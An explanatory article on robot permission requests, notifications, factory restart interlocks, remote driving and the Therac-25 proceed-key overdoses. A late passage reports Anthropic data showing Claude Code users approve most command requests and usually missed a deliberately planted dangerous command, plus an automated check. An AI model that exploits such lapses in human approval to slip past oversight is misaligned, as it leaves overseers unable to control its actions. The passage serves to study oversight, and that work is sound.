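# Asking permission and notifying people before a robot continues after an unexpected condition

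## What a robot can do after something unexpected

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and carries out a task without a person steering each movement. In the broad sense, self-driving cars and computer-controlled machines that act physically on people are also robots. All of them work from a plan, and each eventually meets an unexpected condition, which is an event or state that the plan did not allow for, such as a fault, a collision, an obstacle, or uncertainty about what the sensors are showing. Designers have to decide beforehand how the robot responds and what it tells people about the condition.

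A household robot is carrying groceries to the kitchen counter, where its owner told it to put them, when it detects that another member of the household has just painted the counter. This example is adapted from *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024). The robot could put the bags on the kitchen table and tell nobody, or put them there and message the owner. It could keep holding the bags and ask whether the table will do. It could give the job back by holding out the bags for the owner to put away. Or it could halt until someone comes into the kitchen and clears the stop.

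### Five responses

Four questions separate these responses: whether the robot waits, who decides what happens next, who then acts, and what happens if nobody answers.

| Response | Does the robot wait? | Who decides? | Who acts? | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue silently | No | The robot, by its designers' rules | The robot | Nothing changes, since it asked nobody |
| Continue and notify | No | The robot, by its designers' rules | The robot | It carries on |
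| Ask and wait | Yes, for an answer | The person it asks | The robot | It holds, or falls back on some other safe action |
| Hand over the task | Only until a person takes over | The person who takes over | That person | It needs a fallback, often a controlled stop |
| Stay stopped | Yes, for a deliberate human action | The person who clears the stop | Nobody until then | It stays stopped |

A robot that continues may carry out its old plan (putting the bags on wet paint) or a new one (putting them on the table). Either is silent if no one learns of it. A notification tells a person about the condition without waiting for an answer. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) made a similar distinction in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, which sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. They put information that keeps people aware of a robot's state in one category,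 and commands and permissions in another. The specialists they interviewed found the split between informing and acting useful, but warned that information meant only for awareness can become urgent. For example, a message that the groceries are on the table becomes urgent if the owner remembers that the dog can reach them.

A permission request makes the robot stop or hold until a person approves the next action. It differs from a notification in its default on silence, meaning what the robot does if nobody answers in time. If the robot announces that it will use the table in thirty seconds unless the owner objects, it is giving a notification with a delay, because it will go ahead without the owner's approval. A robot asking for permission would keep holding the bags if nobody answered, though not necessarily forever. After five minutes it might lower them to the floor or try someone else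 in the house. Its designers have to judge which of those actions is harmless enough to need no approval.

In a handover of control, the person has to take over the task instead of just answering a question about it, so a lack of response is harder to deal with. If a robot carrying a bag announces a handover and lets go before anyone has hold of the bag, it will drop the bag. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering vocabulary for automated driving, uses the term "request to intervene" for the alert that a Level 3 system gives when a person needs to take over. A Level 3 system does all the driving under set conditions but relies on someone who is ready to step in. A car at speed cannot pause while that person looks up, so the system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. If the person still does not respond, a separate function of the vehicle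 may bring it to a controlled stop in its path.

A robot that stays stopped, unlike one that asks and waits, has not proposed a next action. An owner can set a waiting robot moving again by approving its proposal from a phone, but a stopped robot needs a reset, a deliberate human action that clears the stop and allows someone to start the machine again. For road vehicles, the corresponding term is minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that a vehicle reaches to lower the risk of a crash when it cannot continue its trip.

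A robot may use several of these responses to a single event. For example, it may halt at the counter, ask about the table, get no answer and then give the job back. In the requirements that Mavridou and colleagues studied, the robot detects the failure, a human typically chooses the response, and the two share the work of carrying it out. Designers therefore have to specify who stabilises the machine, who diagnoses the fault and who decides what happens next, since these may be different people.

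### The people a robot can address

The owner has the robot at their disposal and answers for it. An operator supervises it while it works, a passenger rides in it, and a bystander merely happens to be near. A remote worker deals with it from somewhere else, usually through its cameras, and a regulator sets the conditions under which it may run at all. In a kitchen one person is often owner and operator at once. Roles can also change within minutes. By SAE International's definitions, someone in the driver's seat becomes a passenger while a Level 4 motorway system is driving, and a driver again once they switch it off. (A Level 4 system can bring the car to a minimal risk condition by itself, within the conditions it was built for.)

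In this vocabulary, a passenger has no role in operating the vehicle, and so may have no say in its next movement despite being the person most at risk from it. A Level 4 car may prompt a passenger to take the wheel, but the passenger need not do so, and SAE International does not count the prompt as a request to intervene. The California DMV regulation *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* likewise lets a passenger summon the car and enter a destination but gives them no part in monitoring or driving it.

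The person a robot asks for permission is often not the only person affected by the answer. Suppose a robot in a kitchen asks the owner whether it may use the table, and the owner replies that the counter will be fine. If a painter has spent the morning painting the counter, the robot will ruin that work without having asked the painter. The robot needs an answer from someone it can reach, who has the authority to decide and knows enough to do so. A pedestrian beside a driverless car may meet none of these conditions, and an injured person may be unable to reply. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) makes a corresponding point about explanations, that the people who receive one are only some of its stakeholders.

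In *Expect the Unexpected* (2021), Honig and Oron-Gilad imagine Maggie, who is 85, at a shopping mall with a robot assistant that has stopped recognising obstacles and people. The robot could ask Maggie to lead it by the hand along a clear path, flag the fault to an engineer, or alert customer service. With better connections, it could also call a security guard to store it, or Maggie's daughter to fetch them both. It would ask these people for help but only notify the other shoppers, whom it might walk into, with a signal warning them to stay clear.

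Regulators almost never respond to a robot's request for permission in real time. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, issues permits for driverless testing, which amount to advance permission for a whole class of journeys. Officials don't approve individual manoeuvres, such as driving around a parked van.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice while the vehicle still does all the driving. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed. In another example, the assistant draws a new path around unannounced roadworks.

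In remote driving, a remote driver does part or all of the driving in real time, including braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear. The remote driver has the authority to overrule the automated system's steering and speed. Of the five responses, remote driving is a handover, while remote assistance usually answers a robot that asks and waits. In the kitchen, a worker giving remote assistance would look through the robot's camera and tell it that the paint is dry, and a worker doing the equivalent of remote driving would move its arm with a joystick.

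Whether someone is a remote driver does not depend on their distance from the car. SAE International counts a person who holds down a button on a key fob while a car parks itself as a remote driver, even if that person is sitting in the back seat. Releasing the button stops the car, so the hardware makes stopping the default when the person gives no input. A police officer who tells drivers over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver, because the officer only creates a condition to which the car responds.

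The boundary between remote assistance and remote driving is less clear in practice, partly because an assistant can do more than say yes or no. California's definition of remote assistance includes alerting the system that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition, so an assistant there can begin a stop as well as end one. The British standards body, BSI (2023), excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. Its definition of remote driving includes watching the road from beyond line of sight "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention", so a worker who only watches, ready to brake, counts as driving. International rules have lagged behind in defining remote functions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a record of a proposal to a United Nations working group, lists 19 references to remote functions in a 2026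 UN text on automated driving, with a definition for only one of them, remote termination.

The difference matters when something goes wrong. If the "empty bag" has a brick in it, the assistant made the judgement from camera pictures alone, and the car made the movement.

### Three times for an explanation

A robot's explanation is an account of what it detected, what it did or plans to do, and why. The robot can give the explanation before, during or after the action, and the timing affects what the recipient can do with it.

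When a robot asks permission to act, it should explain the problem so that the owner can make a decision. For example, it could ask "The counter is wet with paint; may I use the table?" instead of "May I continue?", which doesn't mention the paint. Under one NASA requirement in the collection of Mavridou and colleagues, systems that advise on decisions must give their reasons and the consequences of possible actions. For failures, the same researchers want the robot to report the type and severity of the error, because a person who hears only that something failed cannot choose a response.

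An explanation given during the action is a notice, and it is hard to know when anyone wants one. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, propose a simple trigger. For each action, the robot stores a set of actions that a person would expect to come next. If its next step is not in that set, the robot explains the step and adds it to the set, so that it does not explain the same thing every day. The sets can differ from person to person. For example, the owner might wonder why the robot turned away from the counter, even though the painter would not.

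Afterwards, a person can ask the robot for an explanation. *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper on a draft transparency standard, describes a care robot whose user can ask "why did you do that?" and get a simple answer in ordinary language. The answer can change what the user asks for next time. After an accident, investigators and lawyers who were not present need a record of the events leading up to it and, ideally, of the robot's internal decision-making, much as air investigators use a flight recorder. The robot has to store this record before anyone knows it will be needed.

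Some evidence supports telling people early. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) describes an automated-driving study that compared no explanation with explanations given seven seconds before an action, one second before it and seven seconds after it. People understood more when the explanation came earlier, but this result doesn't show whether they would also have made better decisions. However, the survey *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) suggests that an explanation should probably wait if the user is busy with something important. For example, a robot can wait until its owner is off the phone to give a notice about groceries. When it asks for permission, it has to include the explanation with the request, because the owner's answer depends on it.

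### The risks of continuing and of waiting

A robot that continues may do harm it did not foresee. Its plan left out the unexpected condition, and it may have to predict the results of continuing from the same incomplete information. It knows that the table is flat and free of paint, but it may not know that the table has a loose leg. It also can't always detect its own faults. In Honig and Oron-Gilad's example, the robot that can no longer recognise people runs its own diagnostic program, finds no anomaly, and would keep walking through the crowd if left to decide for itself.

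A robot that waits may also do harm, or ask so often that people stop paying attention. The frozen food thaws while the robot stands at the counter. SAE International allows a minimal risk condition to mean stopping in the current path of travel, where the vehicle may block an ambulance. California will penalise robotaxi companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Honig and Oron-Gilad imagine a robot that starts a fire in the mall and alerts an engineer, who alerts a product manager; by the time an answer comes back, the fire may have spread. The robot may even need permission to walk faster than its normal speed, while worried customers jam the call centre. Even without an emergency, each question interrupts somebody, and an owner who has approved forty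 harmless requests may not read the next one. Mavridou and colleagues quote a US Federal Aviation Administration requirement that addresses this problem by calling for the level of automation to adapt at the point where the user "ignores a critical amount of information".

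## Factory robots that a person must reset before they restart

Factories have the oldest form of the permission rule. After a safety stop, an industrial robot stays still until a person has checked that nobody is in danger, cleared the stop and given a new start command. These robots normally work in a robot cell, which Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* defines as a robot application with safeguards that protect people. The safeguards are usually a gated fence with sensors at any openings.

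The rule exists because people can't easily tell what a stationary robot will do next. An arm waiting for a part looks much like one that has broken down. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, warns its inspectors in a technical manual that robot programs are often complex, and that workers may not expect a movement the robot rarely makes. OSHA issued a citation in one case where a robot completed an automated cycle and pinned a worker against a guardrail.

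### From the open gate to the start command

When a box jams on the conveyor in a robot cell, a technician may go in to free it. When she opens the gate, a switch triggers a protective stop, meaning one that a safeguard sets off to protect someone. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires such a gate to trigger a stop whenever it is not closed. If she could reach the arm before it stopped moving, the regulation also requires a lock that holds the gate shut until the danger has passed. In a cell without a gate, a light curtain (a row of beams across an opening), a pressure-sensitive mat or a laser scanner can trigger the stop instead.

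The technician frees the box, walks out and closes the gate. A restart interlock prevents closing the gate alone from restarting the robot. The interlock is needed because the gate switch detects only that the gate is closed, and a colleague who followed her in may still be kneeling behind the arm.

Someone therefore has to check the cell. *Let’s Get Practical* (2015), an article by the safety-sensor maker Omron, quotes the 2012 US robot standard, which calls for start and reset controls in a place with "a clear and unobstructed view of the safeguarded space". If that is not practical, the cell needs sensors that detect people throughout it. If sensors are not practical either, people inside must have emergency stops within reach and get a warning they can see or hear, early enough to leave. The European Union sets out nearly the same order of options.

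A warning alone notifies people but doesn't ask their permission, since the robot starts after a delay unless someone inside reaches an emergency stop. People may also miss the warning. In the Omron article, Tina Hull recalls working in an office with an intercom, where she got so good at blocking out announcements that she occasionally missed an important one.

Once the cell is clear, the technician presses the reset button. Clause 5.2.2, *Manual reset function*, of the control-system standard ISO 13849-1 requires a separate, hand-operated device outside the danger zone with a good view into it. The reset works only if all the safeguards are working. The clause requires a special procedure for cells with corners that nobody can see from outside. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft standard on people fully entering a safeguarded space, lists a manual reset in sequence with a time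 limit. Typically the technician presses one button in the blind corner, walks out, closes the gate and presses a second button before a timer runs out. This ensures that someone has checked the corner before the reset.

The arm still does not move. It needs a separate start command, often from a different panel.

### Why a reset must not restart the robot

The reset clause in ISO 13849-1 requires that a reset "not initiate motion or a hazardous situation by itself". The reset only enables the control system to accept a start command.

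Reset and restart are separate steps partly because the person who can see the cell may not know the state of the work. The technician at the gate can see that the cell is empty, but may not know where in its program the arm stopped or whether the conveyor is ready for the next box. The operator at the main panel may know both but be unable to see the gate. If the reset also started the arm, the technician would be making the operator's decision as well as her own.

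Separating the reset from the restart also makes a mistaken reset less dangerous. If the technician overlooks her colleague and presses the reset button, the arm stays still, and the colleague has some time to shout or to open the gate, which triggers another stop. The control system accepts the reset only when the person releases the button, so a button that has jammed, or that somebody has taped down to save time, does not automatically clear every new stop.

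However, requiring two button presses does not ensure that the operator thinks before each one. An operator who is behind on production can press both without looking, and operators do come to approve by habit, as those of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine did. The reset is also more a check for people in the cell than for the cause of the stop. If a worn cable made the arm jerk and someone hit the emergency stop, a technician can follow the reset procedure exactly, find the cell empty, and restart the arm with the same cable.

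### What the standards and the law require

The robot industry's main safety standard has two parts. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (ISO 10218-1, 2025) covers the robot itself, and *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (ISO 10218-2, 2025) covers the finished application and its cell. Both have separate clauses on emergency stops, protective stops and normal stops, on the restart interlock and reset, and on unexpected start-up. Part 2 also has an annex on how to build the reset functions.

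A table in the 2011 edition distinguishes the two safety stops. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, and only a person can reset it. A person or a sensor can trigger a protective stop, and its reset can be manual or automatic. The "normal stop" is for ending work when nothing is wrong. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, it is partly meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

IEC 60204-1 (2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. In a category 0 stop, the machine loses drive power immediately. In category 1, it keeps power until it has braked under control, and in category 2, it comes to rest with the power still on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Someone must reset it by hand where it was triggered, and the reset may permit a restart but must not start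 the machine itself.

These standards are voluntary. The Machinery Regulation binds anyone who sells machinery in the European Union, and its general rule is that a machine may start only when somebody deliberately operates a control provided for the purpose. The same applies to restarting after a stoppage, "whatever the cause". Further provisions close off particular ways for a machine to start unexpectedly:

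- An emergency stop must work in every operating mode and hold until someone releases it. Releasing it must not restart the machine.
- The stop control takes priority over the start controls, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command.
- A machine must not start unexpectedly when its power or network connection fails or comes back.
- If part of a protective device is missing or fails, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start.

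The Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, and the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force until then. The EU amended the Regulation in July 2026, but *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, still gives the same date. The amendment concerns AI that affects a machine's safety, such as a vision system that detects people. The European Commission now has until 2 August 2028 to add the AI Act's requirements for such systems to the machinery rules.

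### A stop, a message and a Resume button

Doosan Robotics' *Function of Operator Intervention*, a page from a manual for robot arms, describes a stop for when something goes wrong with the work, even if nobody is in danger. If the wire sticks during welding, for example, the welding equipment signals the robot, the arm pauses, and a message appears on the operator's screen. While the message is open, the robot can also signal other equipment, for instance to switch on a lamp.

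The operator can then move the arm backwards or forwards along its path, either by a distance they type in or in preset steps. If the cell has a collaborative zone, they can also guide the arm by hand. When they finish guiding it, the robot compares its position with where it stopped. It shows another message if the tool is more than 20 cm away or if a joint has turned too far (the limit is 10 degrees for the first three joints, 30 for the next two and 60 for the last). The operator has to correct the position before trying again. When they press Resume, the message closes and the program continues from the line where the problem occurred.

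This is a permission request that includes a check, which is useful because an arm that resumes from the wrong place may swing across the workpiece to get back to its path. The check measures only the arm, so the operator still has to judge whether the wire is free.

MiR's *Error handling*, from the manual for a mobile robot that carries loads around factories, explains that an error cancels the robot's current mission. After pressing Reset, the user has to make sure that the robot finishes the job, especially if it was halfway through a delivery.

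### Robots that resume by themselves

A robot that works beside people all day would be of little use if someone had to reset it every time a person came near. ISO therefore developed separate rules for "collaborative applications". It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only the whole application can be collaborative, not the robot by itself. For example, the same arm may be harmless when holding a foam block but dangerous when holding a blade.

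In one collaborative application, the robot measures its distance from the nearest person and stops if that person comes too close. ISO/TS 15066 (2016), a technical specification on collaborative work, allowed the robot to resume automatically when the person moved away, provided it kept a minimum separation. ISO moved most of that specification into ISO 10218-2 in 2025. The EU Machinery Regulation also allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without intervention if doing so "does not lead to a hazardous situation".

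The minimum separation has to cover how far the person and the robot can each travel before the robot is at rest, plus a margin for an outstretched arm and for measurement error. Suppose the robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to stop, and moves 0.3 metres in that time. If it cannot measure the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 metres per second. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the separation is

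1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres.

The robot stops before the person gets closer than that, and may move again once they are further away.

The usual justification for leaving out the reset is that the condition has been sensed and has ended, and that the designers expected people to approach and assessed the risk in advance. In that sense the approach is hardly an unexpected condition, and the robot restarts with permission that its designers gave beforehand for this one event.

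A cell that a person can walk right into generally needs either a manual reset or sensors that cover the inside. A light curtain detects a person only while they are breaking the beams. If they walk through and stand beside the arm, the beams are clear again, and a robot that restarted when the beams cleared would start with someone next to it. A scanner that covers the whole floor detects a person for as long as they are there.

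The weakest part of the argument is the word "over". The scanner can detect that the person is far enough away, but not whether they left everything as it was. They may have put a spanner on the fixture. The scanner also measures the same increase in distance whether a person has finished their work and left or is staggering backwards after the arm hit them. A robot can safely resume automatically when it measures the condition that made stopping necessary and nothing else went wrong.

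After a fault, a robot usually can't confirm that the danger is over, because the broken part may be the one that would have shown it. Under one of the ISO requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected, once a failure is detected, autonomous operation resumes only "after a deliberate restart from outside the collaborative workspace". MiR's mobile robots also wait for a person after most errors, though they clear some themselves. MiR's list of errors includes failed localisation, in which the robot can no longer determine its position and so can't reliably assess whether it is safe to drive on.

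### Authorising restarts and announcing mode changes

The taxonomy that Mavridou and colleagues published in July 2026 gives some idea of how such rules look across industries. They read 42 of 72 candidate sources in full and kept 14, including ISO standards, a NASA standard and US aviation rules. Two researchers independently picked out the requirements, initially agreeing on 87% of them, and a third helped settle doubtful cases. They revised NASA's categories until every requirement fitted, which produced six broad categories and 21 narrower ones. They then tried the scheme on a second collection of 448 requirements, and 412 fitted.

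One of the narrower categories, "System Initiation", requires a person to stay in control and authorise a restart after an emergency stop. It contains only four of the 361 requirements in the first collection, compared with 49 on decision support. A single rule can cover every restart a machine makes, so the low count doesn't mean restarts are unimportant. The researchers also kept only requirements about people and robots working towards a shared goal, which probably excluded many ordinary machine safety rules.

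Ten requirements concern notices that the robot is changing mode, for example from manual to automatic. NASA requires a robot to notify its operator of mode changes in any safety-critical operation, because an operator who is mistaken about the mode may do the wrong thing or fail to act. The notice should leave time to prepare. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires designers to base the early warning of an automation failure on how long the user needs to adjust.

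The paper classifies restarts as led by the human and mode notices as led by the robot, but a factory restart involves both kinds of interaction. The technician who authorises the restart knows the arm is about to move, but a colleague on the far side of the cell does not and needs a notice, even though nobody is asking for their permission.

### Supervisors and operators at a distance

A robot that leaves its cell may have nobody nearby to reset it. European Union rules for autonomous mobile machinery cover machines, such as driverless warehouse trucks, that carry out their own safety functions without constant attention from an operator. Where relevant, these machines must have a supervisory function, which lets a supervisor elsewhere receive information and alerts and give a few orders.

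The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These powers are narrower than those of a remote assistant for a driverless car. They must be available only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. The older rule for reset buttons also required a view of the danger, but here a camera feed can provide it. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

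The machine also has to alert the supervisor to "unforeseen or dangerous situations present or impending" that need their intervention. This is straightforward for dangers the designers anticipated, but harder for unforeseen situations, because the machine may not detect them. For example, a truck that classifies an oil spill as a shadow won't alert anyone. This is partly why the supervisor needs a complete and accurate view, but they may not be watching, since the Regulation describes the surveillance as "non permanent".

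The rules on alerts set no time limit for the supervisor's answer. The machine must stay safe in the meantime, because its control system must perform the safety functions even when a supervisor is giving orders. Machinery that a driver operates by remote control, however, must stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a specified time.

The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, but US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has a comparable rule. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems must be able to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. As with a factory reset, the system may not treat a lack of response as approval. A missile in flight cannot wait for an answer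 as a robot in a cell can, so its designers also need a safe way to end the engagement if none comes.

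## The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine and its proceed key

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine of the 1980s. When it detected a fault, it stopped, displayed a message and waited for the operator. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died from them. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, using lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators. In three of the six accidents, the operator pressed a key to continue after the machine had stopped, and the beam came on again.

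The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven machines. Each could treat shallow tumours with a beam of electrons or deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because the beam had to pass through a filter that absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the wrong equipment in place, the patient would get an enormous dose. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks (circuits and mechanical devices that keep the beam off in an unsafe state). In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection.

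### Suspend and pause

The Therac-25 had two kinds of stop. After a treatment suspend, the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a treatment pause, meant for less serious faults, the operator only had to press P, for "proceed", to resume treatment with the same settings. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, an operator could resume this way up to five times before the machine suspended treatment.

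The pause was a permission request with a sound default, since the beam stayed off until someone pressed the key. But permission was too easy to give. A modern robot cell keeps the reset and the start command separate, whereas on the Therac-25 one keystroke cleared the stop and turned the beam back on. The limit of five applied to key presses, regardless of what had happened to the patient.

In July 1985, a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, shut down five seconds into a treatment with the message "H-tilt" and a display reading "no dose". The operator pressed P, the proceed key, four times. The same thing happened each time, until the machine reached its limit on repeated attempts and suspended treatment. A hospital technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads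 (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment. She died of her cancer that November, but the overdose had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a hip replacement.

Canada's radiation regulator then asked AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend treatment, which would have removed the option of pressing P. Leveson and Turner report that AECL instead cut the number of allowed retries from five to three. The lower limit made no difference four months later in Tyler, Texas, because the operator there pressed the key only once.

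### The Tyler accident of 21 March 1986

The patient had come to the East Texas Cancer Center for his ninth treatment after an operation to remove a tumour from his back. His prescription was 180 rads of electrons. The operator positioned him face down on the table, left the shielded room, closed the door and sat down at the console.

The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to keep the other values. The screen showed that the settings were "verified" and the beam ready, so she pressed B to turn it on.

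After a moment the machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause". A sheet on the side of the machine listed the code as a "dose input 2" error. The dose display showed 6 monitor units, the machine's measure of radiation delivered, out of the 202 she had requested. The patient seemed to have received almost nothing. She pressed P, and the machine shut down again with the same message and the same low reading.

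To the patient inside the room, the first exposure had felt like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back. He knew from his earlier treatments that this was not normal, and he was getting up to find help when the operator pressed P. He felt a shock in his arm and felt as though his hand were leaving his body. He went to the door and pounded on it until she opened it.

A doctor saw the reddened skin and suspected only an electric shock, and the centre used the machine for the rest of the day. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads over an area about a centimetre across. The patient lost the use of his left arm, both legs and his voice, and died five months after the accident.

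The software fault was a timing error. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator finished correcting the mode within that time, one part of the program did not register the change while another acted on it. The turntable moved into position for electrons, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The beam was intense enough to saturate the ion chambers that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading for a massive overdose.

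### Why the approval carried no information

A person's approval is evidence that continuing is safe only if they would have been less likely to give it when continuing was dangerous. The Tyler operator had almost no information about the danger. An AECL technician later testified that "dose input 2" meant a dose that was either too high or too low, so the same message covered a harmless underdose and a lethal overdose. The dose display then indicated an underdose.

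The manuals would not have helped the operator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, found that the operator's manual did not mention the malfunction codes. The maintenance manual listed the codes without explaining them, and neither manual indicated that a malfunction could put a patient at risk.

The operator's experience also gave her reason to press the key. She testified that stops were common and often caused by low dose rates. Until that day, a pause had led to nothing worse than inconvenience. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator was also told in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

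The Tyler operator could not see or hear the patient, who was the only source of evidence apart from the machine's own instruments. The console had audio and video monitors for the treatment room, but that day the audio monitor did not work and the video monitor was unplugged. She had only the machine's wrong measurement to go on when she pressed P to approve continuing. A remote worker who gives a robotaxi a wrong answer has at least seen pictures from its cameras.

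Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the intercom was working. She heard a loud noise and the patient moaning, and rushed into the room. Leveson and Turner do not describe her pressing the proceed key a second time. The working intercom gave her a reason to go in, which the error code had not. The first accident may also have made her more cautious, although AECL had told the hospital that it knew of no overdoses. The patient still died of the overdose on 1 May.

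In a 1987 accident in Yakima, Washington, a different software fault left the turntable in the wrong position. The machine paused with a message that may have vanished before the operator could read it, and he pressed P to continue. The prescription was for 86 rads. AECL estimated that each exposure delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads, so continuing roughly doubled the dose.

### What the corrective plan changed

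Four days after the second Tyler accident, AECL issued its first remedy, a letter telling hospitals to stop using the cursor-up key, remove its cap and tape the switch contacts open. The FDA found the letter inadequate because it did not describe the defect or the hazard, or give a reason for disabling the key. Operators who knew only that they had lost a convenient key had little reason to be careful about anything else.

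The FDA also required a corrective action plan, which went through five revisions. In the first version, dated June 1986, AECL proposed that all 64 numbered malfunctions should suspend treatment. It later wanted to keep the pause for some dose-rate and beam-tilt faults, and to keep the malfunction codes. The FDA objected to both. It regarded faults in the dose-measuring system as safety interlocks, which an operator should not be able to clear with one key, and it wanted better warnings.

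Under the final plan, of July 1987, any interruption related to the dose-measuring system suspended treatment, and the operator had to re-enter every setting before restarting. AECL replaced the cryptic messages with meaningful ones and highlighted those about dose rate. It also added a sensor that let operators see the turntable's exact position, and a hardware circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation.

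Re-entering the settings made it harder to continue by reflex. Leveson (2017) states the general principle in *The Therac-25* that actions leading to a safe state should be easy and actions that can lead to an unsafe one should be hard. But operators may object to the extra work. Before AECL installed the first machine, operators complained that typing the treatment plan took too long, so the company let them copy values by pressing return. That shortcut later played a part in several accidents.

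### Conditions for a meaningful approval

An approval is meaningful only if the person knows what happened, can check it, has a real alternative to saying yes, and receives few enough requests to think about each one.

To understand what happened, an operator needs to know how far to trust the machine's readings. The Therac-25's program did not warn operators when the ion chambers were saturated. A message such as "Dose reading may be wrong; check the patient before continuing" would have been more informative to the Tyler operator than the reading of 6, and would have given her an alternative to pressing P.

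In theory, the operator could have gone into the room or called the hospital physicist, but refusing to continue would have helped only if someone could find the fault. In Hamilton, the technician who came found nothing wrong. After the first Tyler accident, two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault, and one reportedly explained that the machine could not overdose a patient. An operator who refused to continue would have delayed the day's treatments and then got the same machine back.

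Most of the evidence on alarm frequency since then has come from hospitals. Staff who hear alarms constantly tend to become less sensitive to them and respond late or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites a figure of about 820 device alarms per intensive care patient per day, and earlier findings that more than 80% of alarms need no action. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an interview study, an intensive care nurse said of the same alarm repeatedly sounding for a patient who has been there for days, "I would just press the button to silence it."

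Staff tune out some alarms more than others. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. The median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. Responses to high-severity alarms slowed by one second for every 128 extra alarms per hour, while responses to low-severity alarms slowed by one second for about every five. Staff therefore seem to keep responding quickly to serious alarms when they trust the severity label, but the Therac-25 labelled its worst fault as minor.

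Software agents now make many permission requests. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and swapped one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

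These numbers give a rough measure of what an approval is worth. Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous, and that a user approves 97% of the safe ones and, like the testers, 86.4% of the dangerous ones. The share of approved commands that are dangerous is then

(0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.0089.

The user's review lowers the risk from 1% to 0.89%, but only to 0.98% at the refusal rate seen after 50 requests.

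The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, though Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. Plans may be the more useful comparison. The agent presents each plan for approval as a whole, and users reject 39% of them. Some of those users may have wanted something different, but they had evidently read the plan.

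### The software fault and the missing interlocks

The proceed key arguably did not cause the overdoses. Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue in the accidents". The Therac-20 had the same software error, but its protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed its effects when new students, who made unusual editing mistakes, kept blowing the machine's fuses. The second Tyler patient died although nobody is known to have pressed P. Better messages would not have saved him, because the machine reported the fault only after the beam had burned him.

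The objection is right about the first exposure, but it doesn't cover the later ones in Hamilton, Tyler and Yakima, which the machine delivered because an operator had approved them. It also doesn't cover the unheeded warnings. Eight months before the first Tyler accident, the Hamilton machine stopped five times during one patient's treatment, and the clinic kept treating patients that day because stops were normal.

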